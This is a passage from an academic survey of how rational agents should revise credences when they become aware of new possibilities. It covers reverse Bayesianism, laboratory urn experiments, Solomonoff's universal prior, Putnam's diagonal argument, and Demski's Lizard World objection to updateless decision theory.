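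Another approach is to require an agent's present and future credences to fit together. If its present credences are not a weighted average of those it might adopt under its plan, a bettor can offer it some bets now and others later that together lose it money whatever happens. An alternative set of credences would also be more accurate in every possible world. This supports the *Weak Reflection Principle*, which requires present credences to be such an average. When an agent learns evidence, the principle leads to conditionalization if we also require it to become certain of what it learns. But the principle permits some very odd plans for awareness growth. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives a credence of 1/2 to her friend Jan being on the political left and 1/2 to Jan being on the right. She plans to lower her credence in "left" to 5/12 if she thinks of a distinction within the left,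 and to raise it to 7/12 if she thinks of one within the right. The principle permits this plan because 5/12 and 7/12 average to 1/2, even though neither change has any rationale.

The most restrictive arguments use the old credences to evaluate the new ones directly. When an agent learns something, it stops caring how accurate its credences are in worlds that the evidence excludes. If it then uses its old credences to calculate expected accuracy, the new credences that score highest are those given by conditionalization. A similar argument replaces accuracy with the value of the agent's decisions. In a refinement, no world has been excluded, so the calculation favors keeping the old credences in the old propositions, a rule Pettigrew calls *Conservatism*. In an expansion, the old credences don't cover all the possibilities, so the agent can't calculate an expected value, and the old credences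 again don't constrain the new ones.

Conservatism matches what Karni and Vierø require for refinements, but Pettigrew thinks conservatism is too strict. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives 1/3 each to "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. She might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, making "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", because those are the credences she would have set if she had known about all four positions from the outset. Macé and colleagues ask an updateless agent to revise its prior on similar grounds. If they are right, the agent can't assume that the old ratios will still hold.

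In an expansion, a betting argument gives the agent some reason to lower its total credence in the old possibilities. Suppose the new possibility is that Jan is a leftist, and the agent keeps a credence of 1/3 in each of the original three positions. It will pay £1 for each of three bets, which pay £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. The agent breaks even if she is any of these and loses £3 if she is a leftist, so it can lose but never gain. The argument doesn't show how far the total should fall, or that the three credences should stay equal.

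Pettigrew explains these mixed results by suggesting that an agent may no longer have good reason to rely on its old credences. An agent that learns some evidence can usually keep relying on its prior, because it had already considered that it might learn this. But an unforeseen possibility can make it doubt whether it set the prior sensibly. This doubt is usually limited to related credences. Someone who has just thought of leftists may reconsider Jan's politics, but she has no reason to reconsider what she ate for breakfast.

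Schipper shows that even slight doubt about the prior can produce what looks like a violation of the rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that makes a claim and its negation equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes the claim twice as likely as its negation. It acts on the prior it has most confidence in. When it becomes aware of a second claim, it sees ten ways to extend the first prior and divides the 90% equally among them, giving each 9%. It sees only one way to extend the second prior, so that extension gets the full 10%. The agent now acts on the second prior's extension, so the ratio between the original claim and its negation changes, even though every extension preserves the ratios of the prior it came from. The example depends on the agent acting on a single prior. If it averaged the priors by its confidence in them, its credence in the original claim would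 be about 52% both before and after.

### Laboratory tests with urns

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism in two experiments. The first involved 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, who watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190 tokens. Without being told these numbers, they estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed a ball worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied the second urn's 15 balls into the first. Participants estimated the probabilities again, with payments designed to reward honest answers. To surprise people without deceiving them, the experimenters warned some participants that new balls might be added. They gave the others no warning, but made sure the new balls did not affect the first payment.

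Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1, so almost nobody left any probability for an unknown prize. Afterwards, participants lowered their estimates for the known prizes by about 8 to 14 percentage points on average. The average ratio between these estimates changed little, by less than 0.04 in every group. In one group of 100, significantly more people shifted the ratio one way than the other, but the average shift was tiny. These results are stronger evidence about averages than about individuals, since only 68 of the 343 people in the analysis kept their ratio exactly constant.

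In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick drew 30 colored marbles from each of four virtual urns. The plan was for 300 participants, but the sample fell short because of the pandemic. After each draw, participants estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each color they had seen, and how many were of colors they had not yet seen. When a new color appeared, the estimated ratios among the colors already seen did not change significantly in any of nine tests, after correcting for the number of tests. About a third of participants still expected another color after the last draw.

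The participants' estimates for unseen colors work like a catch-all. In a presentation of the results, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) reported that after a new color appeared, the estimates for that color and the remaining unseen colors added up to more than the earlier catch-all estimate, so participants had not simply divided it. The researchers attribute this to a known bias, in which people give a possibility more probability once it is spelled out.

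Becker and colleagues conclude that reverse Bayesianism is compelling both as a description of behavior and as a norm. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second. In the first experiment, pouring in new balls could not change the ratio of 24 to 36, and participants had enough information to work this out. They were right to keep their ratios roughly constant because of how the urn worked, but this doesn't show that every discovery calls for constant ratios. And unlike Anna, who had not conceived of en passant, they could already conceive of a ball with another number on it. The results do show that ordinary people can come close to following the rule, which matters if it is supposed to guide them.

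The published study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), also examines situations in which the old model may not carry over into the new one. When the regime could change completely, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a very different one. That may well have been sensible, so an agent revising its prior has to judge whether its old model still applies.

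## Is becoming aware of a hypothesis itself evidence?

Some discoveries bear on the old possibilities, unlike the new ball in the urn experiments, which had no bearing on how many balls of each old kind the urn held. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a man, here called Carl, who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair, rather than being warm friends or mere acquaintances. Then another friend suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party for his birthday. Carl had not thought of this, and he now finds an affair less likely compared with a warm friendship. This violates reverse Bayesianism, which would keep the ratio of those two probabilities fixed.

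Carl might change his mind for two reasons. The content of the new hypothesis matters, because a party would explain the visit without an affair. It may also matter that this friend raised it, because the friend may know something about the couple's plans. The two reasons can support opposite conclusions.

### How a new idea changes old comparisons

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before that evening Carl's credence was 5% in an affair, 60% in a warm friendship and 35% in a mere acquaintance. He thought the chance of such a secret visit was 50% if they were having an affair, 1% if they were warm friends and 0.2% if they were acquaintances. Conditionalizing on the visit raises his credence in an affair to 79%. Then he thinks of the party and realizes that warm friends had a further 5% chance of meeting that evening to plan it. This raises the chance of the visit given a warm friendship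 from 1% to 6%.

| | Before the visit | After the visit | After thinking of the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 5% | 79% | 41% |
| Warm friends | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Acquaintances | 35% | 2% | 1% |

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can object that such cases mix awareness growth with ordinary learning, since Carl has also heard something from a friend. But suppose the idea comes to him on his own while he is brushing his teeth. The chance of the visit given a warm friendship still rises from 1% to 6%, and the last column of the table stays the same. Carl has found, without any new evidence, that one of his old hypotheses explains his old evidence better than he thought.

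The objection is stronger against another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, and these opinions changed after Einstein proposed special relativity. Steele and Stefánsson attribute the change to physicists becoming aware of the theory and then accepting it. Acceptance depended partly on experiments, so some of the change was ordinary learning.

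Their third example is a refinement. A woman wonders whether the film at her local cinema will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She speaks both languages poorly, and it occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she first thought the two genres equally likely. If she now gives easy language 80%, and thinks 70% of films with easy language and 30% of those with difficult language are thrillers, her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 50%.

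One might say that she is only correcting sloppy reasoning, because she already knew about the owner and should have expected a simple film. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had not considered that a film could be simple in its language, so she could not make the inference until her awareness grew. Another defence is that she changes her beliefs in two steps, first splitting each possibility while leaving thrillers at 50%, and then learning that easy language is likely. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because she has no experience at that moment to learn from.

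They are right that nothing new happens to her, but she already has evidence from what she knows about the owner. If she sets that aside, she may well find thrillers and comedies equally likely both before and after she thinks of language. In Carl's case too, the 5% and 60% from before the visit can stay the same. A defender could therefore keep the rule for credences that take no evidence into account and give it up for the credences people actually have. But even this narrower rule may still fail, because the person in Pettigrew's example who discovered that there are two kinds of liberal knew nothing about Jan's politics and still had a reason to change her ratios.

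Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, *Awareness Rigidity*, which lets the ratios change as long as conditionalizing on the old possibilities would restore the old credences. Carl satisfies it if he treats the party as a new possibility alongside the old ones, because his credences return to 79%, 19% and 2% given that there is no party. The cinemagoer violates it, because her discovery is a refinement and the rule would keep her credence in thrillers at 50%. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could also violate it in an expansion.

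### One possibility under two descriptions

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a case in which an agent cannot follow reverse Bayesianism without ruling out the new possibility. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives a credence of 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob. She has not considered any tenant but Bob, so she also gives 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

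"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, so their ratio was 1. But the second is now true if either Bob or the other tenant is singing, and only one person is:

P_new(a tenant) = P_new(Bob) + P_new(the other tenant).

If the ratio between the guest's credences in Bob and in "a tenant" stays at 1, the other tenant must get a credence of 0. Limiting the rule to pairs that exclude each other doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover all the possibilities, so each must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob must get 0.5 too, which again leaves 0 for the other tenant. The guest can't accept the 0 now and raise it later either, because conditionalization can't raise a credence of 0.

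She has to decide which ratio to give up. If she gives the other tenant 0.2, she could keep the landlord and Bob equal at 0.4 each, which raises "a tenant" to 0.6. Or she could leave the landlord at 0.5 and lower Bob to 0.3. Mahtani finds the first option more natural, because there are now more tenants who might be singing.

An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's paper contained a restricted rule that gives this answer. The rule preserves the ratio of two old propositions' probabilities if both propositions are incompatible with the new possibility, or if supposing the new possibility is true doesn't change the ratio. It applies to the landlord and Bob, but not to the landlord and "a tenant".

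Mahtani then describes a second case with the same formal structure. An observer watching someone prepare to toss a fair ten-pence coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he gives probability 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then he becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule keeps the probabilities of heads and the lion equal, so if Stonehenge gets 0.2, they each fall to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6. That is wrong, because a new picture on one side doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land with that side up. Heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.3. Since the two cases have the same structure but need different answers, Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction can fix the rule.

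Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that an agent must settle how its old propositions correspond to its new ones before extending its credences to them. Romanovskiy describes an *embedding*, from Roussos's earlier work, which matches each old proposition with one new proposition. Before the discovery, "Bob" and "a tenant" were true in the same possibilities, so they count as one proposition and can have only one match. If the guest matches it with "Bob", the landlord and Bob stay equally likely. If the observer matches his old "tails, lion" with "tails, whatever the picture", his credence in heads stays at 0.5. Keeping the ratios between credences in matched propositions then gives the right answer in both cases.

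Choosing the match is difficult. Roussos proposes, as a partial answer, that agents choose conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery doesn't disturb. This seems to suit the coin, since the observer's division of the outcomes into two sides never depended on the picture. But matching doesn't help with the film, because the ratio of "thriller" to "comedy" changes even though the old "thriller" obviously corresponds to the new one.

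Romanovskiy gives another case of this kind. Jill, a quiz contestant, has to say which period Offa of Mercia ruled in. She has no idea, so she sets her credence in each period by its share of the 2,000 years after 1 AD. She gives the Middle Ages 650 years and the modern period 200, which makes the Middle Ages 3.25 times as likely. When a friend mentions the early, high and late Middle Ages, Jill realizes that the Middle Ages began earlier than she had thought. If she now gives them 900 years (an invented figure), the ratio becomes 4.5. A defender of the rule could call this ordinary learning, since the friend's remark is evidence about how historians use the term. Romanovskiy instead draws the practical lesson that when the rule fails, the agent can learn from how it fails what to reconsider, which for Jill is the length of the periods.

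### Awareness growth as finer discernment

Another response is that awareness growth does not require a new kind of probability theory. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can treat every case as a refinement. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. The book could be neither, so the space of possibilities must also contain "something else". On hearing of short stories, the person splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", and the old propositions remain in place. De Canson calls this an increase in discernment, because the person can now distinguish possibilities that used to look alike.

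Critics say that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to a catch-all, the hypothesis that something other than the listed possibilities is true. De Canson answers that people sometimes do. For example, someone who receives a book from a lover of experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A hypothesis that someone fully understands can be just as hard to assess. A recipient who has never discussed books with the giver may have no idea how likely a novel is compared with poems.

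On this view, Mahtani's guest could already form the idea of a tenant other than Bob by combining "a tenant" with "not Bob". If she had given it even a small credence, "Bob" and "a tenant" would never have been equally likely, and their ratios would not have conflicted. If she had assumed that no such tenant could exist, this would be, according to de Canson, a case of a wider problem for orthodox Bayesianism, which expects agents to recognize every logical relation between propositions.

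De Canson explains how to represent awareness growth and explicitly treats the question of which norms govern it as separate. Her view therefore doesn't answer the film example, which everyone already describes as a refinement. It explains where short stories fit among the possibilities before anyone thought of them, but not how much of the credence in "something else" they should get, or whether novels should stay as likely as before.

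### What the discovery itself can reveal

Carl still has to consider why his friend mentioned a party. If there is one, this friend has probably been invited and would try not to spoil the surprise. Suppose he would mention it with a probability of 10% if it were real and 40% if it were not. Once Carl has the hypothesis in mind, he can treat the remark like any other evidence:

new odds of a party = old odds × P(remark | party) / P(remark | no party).

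Once Carl had thought of the party, his credence in it was about 49%. Conditionalizing on the friend's remark lowers this to 19% and raises his credence in an affair from 41% to 64%. The content of the suggestion made an affair look less likely, but the fact that this friend made it partly reversed the change. If a friend who can't keep secrets had made the remark, it would have favored the party. A further problem arises if the speaker wants to influence Carl, because the remark may then depend more on the speaker's aims than on whether there is a party.

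The timing of an idea is evidence about the idea only if it depends on whether the idea is true. Carl thought of a party after the visit, when he badly wanted an innocent explanation, and he would probably have found one whether or not it was correct. He should consider how well a party explains the visit, but he would be counting the visit twice if he also favored the party explanation because the visit brought it to mind.

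Mahtani suggests that something in the tone of the singing might make the guest think of another tenant. If that tone is more likely when a stranger is singing, it also raises her credence in "a tenant". The observer of the coin toss might become aware of the Stonehenge design by seeing a different coin, but this is no evidence that his own coin will land tails. Mahtani argues that conditionalization can explain both results, provided the person had some credence in the new possibility all along.

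Mahtani defends this proviso with two versions of the story. In the first, the guest is visiting for the first time and the flat looks like communal accommodation. In the second, the guest is a close friend of both men and has often stayed in their small, homely flat. In both versions, she has never considered that there might be another tenant, but if the singer turned out to be one, she would be mildly surprised in the first and astonished in the second. Mahtani infers that the guest already had an attitude to the possibility, in the form of dispositions to react or bet in certain ways.

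This also suggests that the ease with which an idea comes to mind may not be further evidence for it. The first-time visitor may readily think of another tenant because she has noticed how the flat looks. The ease then reflects information she already has, so she shouldn't count it separately. An idea can also come easily for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as a film she saw the night before.

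Mahtani acknowledges that her account, on which people had credences all along, implies that they were not unaware in many of the standard examples. She doesn't extend the account to radically new concepts, and it is hard to see what attitude a physicist in 1850 could have had to special relativity. Conditionalization also doesn't explain why a person's credences should change when an idea occurs to them without new evidence. Mahtani regards this as a general challenge for Bayesians. For example, a philosopher can consider three propositions for some time, suddenly see how they are related, and reasonably change her credences, although she was aware of all three throughout.

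Thinking of an obvious possibility for the first time can also be evidence that one's list of possibilities was incomplete, and one may reasonably suspect that other things are missing. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the probability of the catch-all depends on the agent's past experience of limited awareness. De Canson's physicists could reason similarly from the long record of abandoned theories. An agent that already has a catch-all can make this inference by conditionalization.

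### What belongs in a revised prior

An agent that revises its prior can't preserve every old probability ratio, as Mahtani's example of the guest shows. On Roussos's view, it should preserve the ratios between the propositions it has matched. Steele and Stefánsson would let it keep a ratio only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, and the agent has to judge that case by case. De Canson's view keeps the old propositions but doesn't fix their probabilities. On Mahtani's view, the agent should look to the attitudes it already had towards possibilities it had not consciously considered.

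An agent may have to change its policy even if it can keep the ratios between its main hypotheses. Under Carl's revised prior, a warm friendship can still be twelve times as likely as an affair. But "affair and secret visit" was about four times as likely as "warm friends and secret visit" under his old prior, and is the less likely of the two under his revised prior. If he had committed to confronting his partner after such a visit, the second comparison would be the relevant one.

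An agent should treat facts about how it discovered a hypothesis as evidence, not as part of its prior. Carl's revised prior should include how likely his friend is to mention a party if there is one, but not the fact that his friend mentioned one. This distinction can change what an updateless agent does. Suppose that in the counterfactual mugging, people hear about No-mega only when the coin has landed tails. An agent whose prior included the fact that it had heard about No-mega would give heads a credence of 0 and refuse to pay Omega, for the same reason as an agent that conditionalizes. An agent that adds only the idea of No-mega to its prior still gives heads a credence of one half, so its choice depends on how likely it was to meet No-mega. That probability may be hard to estimate if the agent's only reason to take No-mega seriously is that somebody mentioned it.

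## Could a universal prior or more computation remove unawareness?

An agent whose prior contained every hypothesis would never have to add one. It would assign a probability to No-mega before anyone mentioned it. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seems to come close to this. He treated every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Programs are easy to list, so he did not have to foresee any scientific theory. Dai's updateless agent also starts from a list of programs, so such a prior looks like a natural choice for it.

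### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff's agent encodes its observations as a string of 0s and 1s and tries to predict the next digit. It needs a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the prior probability of a string b as

M(b) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summing over the programs p that make the computer print a string beginning with b.

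The sum, which leaves out programs that only add unnecessary digits to a shorter one, is roughly the chance of getting b by tossing a coin to write the program. Coin tosses produce any particular 20-digit program with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million, so a hypothesis whose shortest program has n digits gets a weight of about 2^−n. For example, a two-line program can print zeros forever, but printing ten zeros and then ones takes a longer program that counts to ten. After seeing ten zeros, the agent therefore expects another zero.

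Suppose Anna had started with such a prior, and that adding en passant to a program for chess makes it 10 binary digits longer (an invented figure). The version with the rule would begin about a thousand times less probable than the version without it, since 2^10 is 1,024, but its probability would not be zero. When her opponent took the pawn, conditionalization would rule out the programs without the rule and raise the probability of those with it. Anna would learn the rule in the ordinary way, without the expansion of awareness she needed before.

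The prior also comes with a guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives for any weighted mixture of hypotheses. Suppose a predictor that gave probability p to the digit that came up loses −log₂ p points, so that it loses nothing if it was certain and 1 point if it gave one half. Let w be the weight of some hypothesis h in the mixture. The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms, one of which is w × P_h(x), and no term is negative. So

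P_mix(x) ≥ w × P_h(x), and therefore loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + (−log₂ w).

If h has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most 10 points more than h, however long the string is. An agent with a mixture of all computable hypotheses would lose at most a fixed number of points more than the best of them, whichever that turned out to be.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Every hypothesis in the mixture is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities, but nature might not be computable. There are far more infinite strings than programs, so most strings have no program that prints them. Sterkenburg considers the reply that the people and machines making predictions are presumably limited to computable methods even if nature isn't. The guarantee holds for every string, including uncomputable ones, so no method that anyone could use would do much better than the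 mixture.

This would be a good reply if anyone could use the mixture. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. His proof is a recipe for a string that defeats any given computable predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next digit is 1.
2. If the answer is below one half, make the next digit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
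3. Show the predictor the digit and start again.

The predictor never gives the digit that comes up a probability above one half. Yet the string is computable, because a program can run the predictor and do the opposite. If the predictor treats the digits as tosses of a fair coin, the recipe produces only zeros, and after a million of them the predictor still gives even odds. Neth concludes that every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable infinite string. A prior that an agent could calculate therefore has the same kind of gap as Liudmila's list of restaurants.

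The proof does not apply to Solomonoff's prior, because that prior is not computable. In the version that the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous, the sum includes programs that stop producing output at some point. Nobody has a general way to tell these from slow programs, so an agent can only run more programs for longer to improve its estimate of M(b), which never falls. Because the sum includes programs that stop, the probabilities of the two possible next digits can add up to less than 1. The missing probability belongs to those programs and not to hypotheses that the prior leaves out, so it is not a catch-all. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a technical necessity.

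Predictions are even harder to compute than the prior, because a prediction is a ratio of two rising estimates, so it can rise or fall. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) works out how far from computable several versions of the prior are.) A program's estimates of a prediction converge to the right value, but an agent can't know how close they are, and it has to stop at some point and act. As Sterkenburg points out, if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and no longer universal. If no program could make that decision, it makes little sense to say that the ideal is within the agent's reach.

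Putnam thought scientists did better than any such formula, and he described a method that relies on people to propose hypotheses. At each moment, it accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and keep it. In effect, Putnam replaced a complete prior with growing awareness. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, answers that a Bayesian can also wait for proposals, and that once a program supplies the proposals, Putnam's method is itself a program, so the recipe produces a string that defeats it.

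Growing awareness therefore doesn't give a computable agent the guarantee that its prior lacks. It only lets the agent fill a gap after someone has pointed it out, which may still be very useful.

### Agents smaller than their world

An agent could meet a string made to defeat its own predictor even in the children's game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the agent tries to match its opponent's coin, and the opponent has a copy of the agent's program. The opponent can run the copy to see what the agent expects and then do the opposite, so its moves follow Putnam's recipe.

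In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks whether a computable predictor could at least be universal over large sets of simple strings. The recipe for defeating a predictor limits how large these sets can be, because the program for the defeating string consists of the predictor's own program and a short instruction to do the opposite. A predictor that learned every string with a program of up to n digits would therefore need a program of nearly n digits. An agent lives in a world that contains it and much else, and it can't be sure of learning patterns even slightly more complex than itself.

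The same difficulty arises when an agent thinks about its own future. Demski (2024) notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) that an agent considering every way its later beliefs might turn out has to fit those beliefs inside its present ones. That may be impossible if its later self is as large or larger.

An agent can approximate Solomonoff's prior by running only the shorter programs, each for a limited time. But an agent that could run a quintillion programs would cover only those shorter than about 60 binary digits, and 60 binary digits encode fewer than eight letters of ordinary text. A cleverer search would do better, but the agent would have to choose which programs to try, and the rest wouldn't affect its decision. By Steele and Stefánsson's definition, it would be unaware of those untried programs, because it couldn't take them into account without reflecting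 further.

### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Neth contrasts a natural universal computer, for which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" one, for which the reverse is true. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.) An agent with the gruesome computer will expect a one after a row of zeros. Solomonoff's theory doesn't specify which computer to use.

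Defenders answer that the choice of universal computer matters less as data come in. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so the length of the shortest program for a string differs by at most a constant between the two, and their predictions almost surely converge. This is true, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, so the result guarantees nothing about predictions of the next digit or the next thousand.

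Neth shows that the answer also fails for approximations. Each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable string, but different approximations may rule out different strings. If one rules out a string that another allows, the convergence theorem no longer applies. By a result of Nielsen and Stewart, the one that allows the string must then give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same strings would make them share assumptions about the world beyond its being computable, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

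An updateless agent has a further reason not to rely on convergence. The two priors converge in their predictions after the agent has conditionalized on a lot of evidence, but an updateless agent judges its policy by the prior. If No-mega is simple to describe in one language and complicated in another, two updateless agents may disagree forever about whether to pay Omega, even if they have seen exactly the same things. (The disagreement only affects cases in which what an agent does in one situation changes what it gets in another. Where situations are independent of each other, an updateless agent acts as an updating one would.)

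### Failing to derive a theorem and lacking a concept

An agent that approximates Solomonoff's prior could reach any given program by computing for longer. So perhaps its unawareness is only a failure to work out the consequences of what it already represents. A chess player who knows the rules can still miss a forced checkmate, even though the rules and the position determine whether there is one. This is a failure of *logical omniscience*. Standard Bayesian theory has trouble with such failures too, since it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth.

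Pettigrew offers a remedy in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning*. Building on an idea of Ian Hacking's, he replaces the logically possible worlds with the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out by reasoning. For the chess player, these include worlds where the checkmate works and worlds where it fails, although only one kind is logically possible. When she works through the moves, she rules out the impossible worlds and adjusts her credences much as she would after learning any other fact.

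*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm for an agent in this position. The algorithm assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and improves them as it runs. Its probabilities must be such that no bettor with an efficient strategy can win unlimited amounts against them while risking only a limited amount. For example, the algorithm can learn to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a far-off decimal digit of π until it has had time to calculate the digit.

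Solomonoff's prior can't represent this kind of doubt. The program for π is short, while a program that prints π with one digit changed has to specify which digit and what to change it to. Worlds with the right digit therefore get most of the weight from the start, as if the digit had already been calculated. Solomonoff's agent is uncertain about which program it lives in, but not about what any given program will print. This difference can affect a decision if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, as in a variant that Demski discusses. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each value a probability of one half and value paying at $4,950. Solomonoff's agent gives little weight to the world in which paying would have earned $10,000.

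There are good theories of how to be uncertain about logic, but they don't easily extend to unawareness. Someone who hasn't derived a theorem can still plan for the result. A commenter discussing updateless agents imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, where a long calculation reveals which is which. An agent can decide in advance to do the calculation and open the right envelope. If there is no time, it can leave both closed, because opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. It can make these plans because it understands the question before it knows the answer. Anna can't plan to check whether en passant is a rule, because she isn't aware of the move.

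She also couldn't have deduced the en passant rule, because it doesn't follow from the other rules of chess, and the game is consistent without it. Anna might have come up with it by going through every possible variant of chess, but she would also have come up with countless rules that nobody plays by. To learn which one was real, she needed the rulebook or a player who knew it.

Carl, by contrast, already knew that people throw surprise parties and that his partner and his friend might plan one together. With more time to think, he might well have combined these facts and thought of a party. More computation would probably remove much everyday unawareness of this kind. It might even supply new concepts, as when a mathematician defines a new kind of object to prove a theorem about old ones. But even then, the new idea adds a world to those the person was considering, as the idea of a party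 did for Carl, whereas a derivation in Pettigrew's model removes worlds the person already had in mind.

Logical induction doesn't close this gap, because its language is fixed from the start. A rich enough formal language can describe any program, so it contains a sentence equivalent to "en passant is legal". But at any stage the algorithm has processed only finitely many sentences, and nothing links that sentence to the pawn Anna is going to move. Calling her unaware of a consequence of what she represents would stretch "represents" to cover everything her language could express.

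### Lizard World

Demski argues that a broad prior would harm an updateless agent even if it could have one. People who say that such an agent pays Omega assume that it has learned enough about the world to recognize the problem, and that nothing else in its prior affects the choice. Demski thinks the second assumption is implausible if the agent started with something like Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to a great many bizarre worlds.

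One of these is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They handsomely reward any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Let q be the agent's prior probability of finding itself in Lizard World and R the reward there. With the usual sums of money, and all the remaining probability on Earth,

value of paying = (1 − q) × $4,950, and value of refusing = q × R.

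Refusing is better if R is greater than $4,950 × (1 − q)/q. The following figures are an illustration.

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which refusing is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about $4.95 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about $4.95 billion |

A low probability for lizards gives limited protection, because a short program can specify an enormous reward. "Ten to the power of a hundred" takes very few digits to write, and the prior only halves a program's weight for each extra digit. If there is no upper limit on how much the agent values a reward, the reward can easily grow faster than the probability falls.

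An agent on Earth can see that it isn't in Lizard World, so if it conditionalizes, the lizards no longer affect its decision. But an updateless agent keeps judging its policy by its prior, so it still refuses to pay because of lizards it knows it will never meet. It gives up a policy worth $4,950 on Earth, and gaining that value was the whole reason for being updateless in the counterfactual mugging.

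Demski imagines a critic who says that this is not a mistake, because an updateless agent does worse in one situation only when it expects to gain more in others. Demski replies that this is a good reason only if the prior deserves trust. In a thought experiment, we stipulate that the coin is fair and that the prior gives it even odds. An agent that starts with every program it can list has no such assurance that its prior is accurate about the lizards.

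However, trusting the prior less is risky, because an agent that ignores remote possibilities whenever they seem silly from its current perspective could also dismiss the heads outcome of Omega's coin toss.

### Nosy neighbours

Lizard World is an example of what Demski calls a *nosy neighbour*, a hypothesis on which what matters in one world depends on what the agent does in another. He explained the idea with an agent that doesn't know whether it should value puppies or rainbows. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and will learn which is true before it acts. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what matters, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are.

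| Policy | Value with ordinary hypotheses | Value with nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever the evidence favors | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever the evidence disfavors | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, the best policy is to follow the evidence, so being updateless does no harm. Nosy hypotheses also assign value to what happens in the other world. Under the nosy rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are worth 100 in the rainbow world and another 100 in the puppy world, so always making them has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100. The agent makes rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies.

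The commenter who proposed the envelopes asked when a nosy hypothesis would make sense, since it would be like thinking that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski answered that a world can contain computations that model other worlds, so a hypothesis can attach value to what happens in them. But his argument doesn't depend on nosy hypotheses being sensible. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to remove without learning. He added that someone who found these hypotheses sensible could treat them as additional counterfactual muggings and be content with the result.

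### Is this only a problem for updateless agents?

One commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians face similar traps. Someone might never eat an apple because they have a high prior for a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. A reasonable prior would presumably give such gods a low probability, and it could do the same for lizards.

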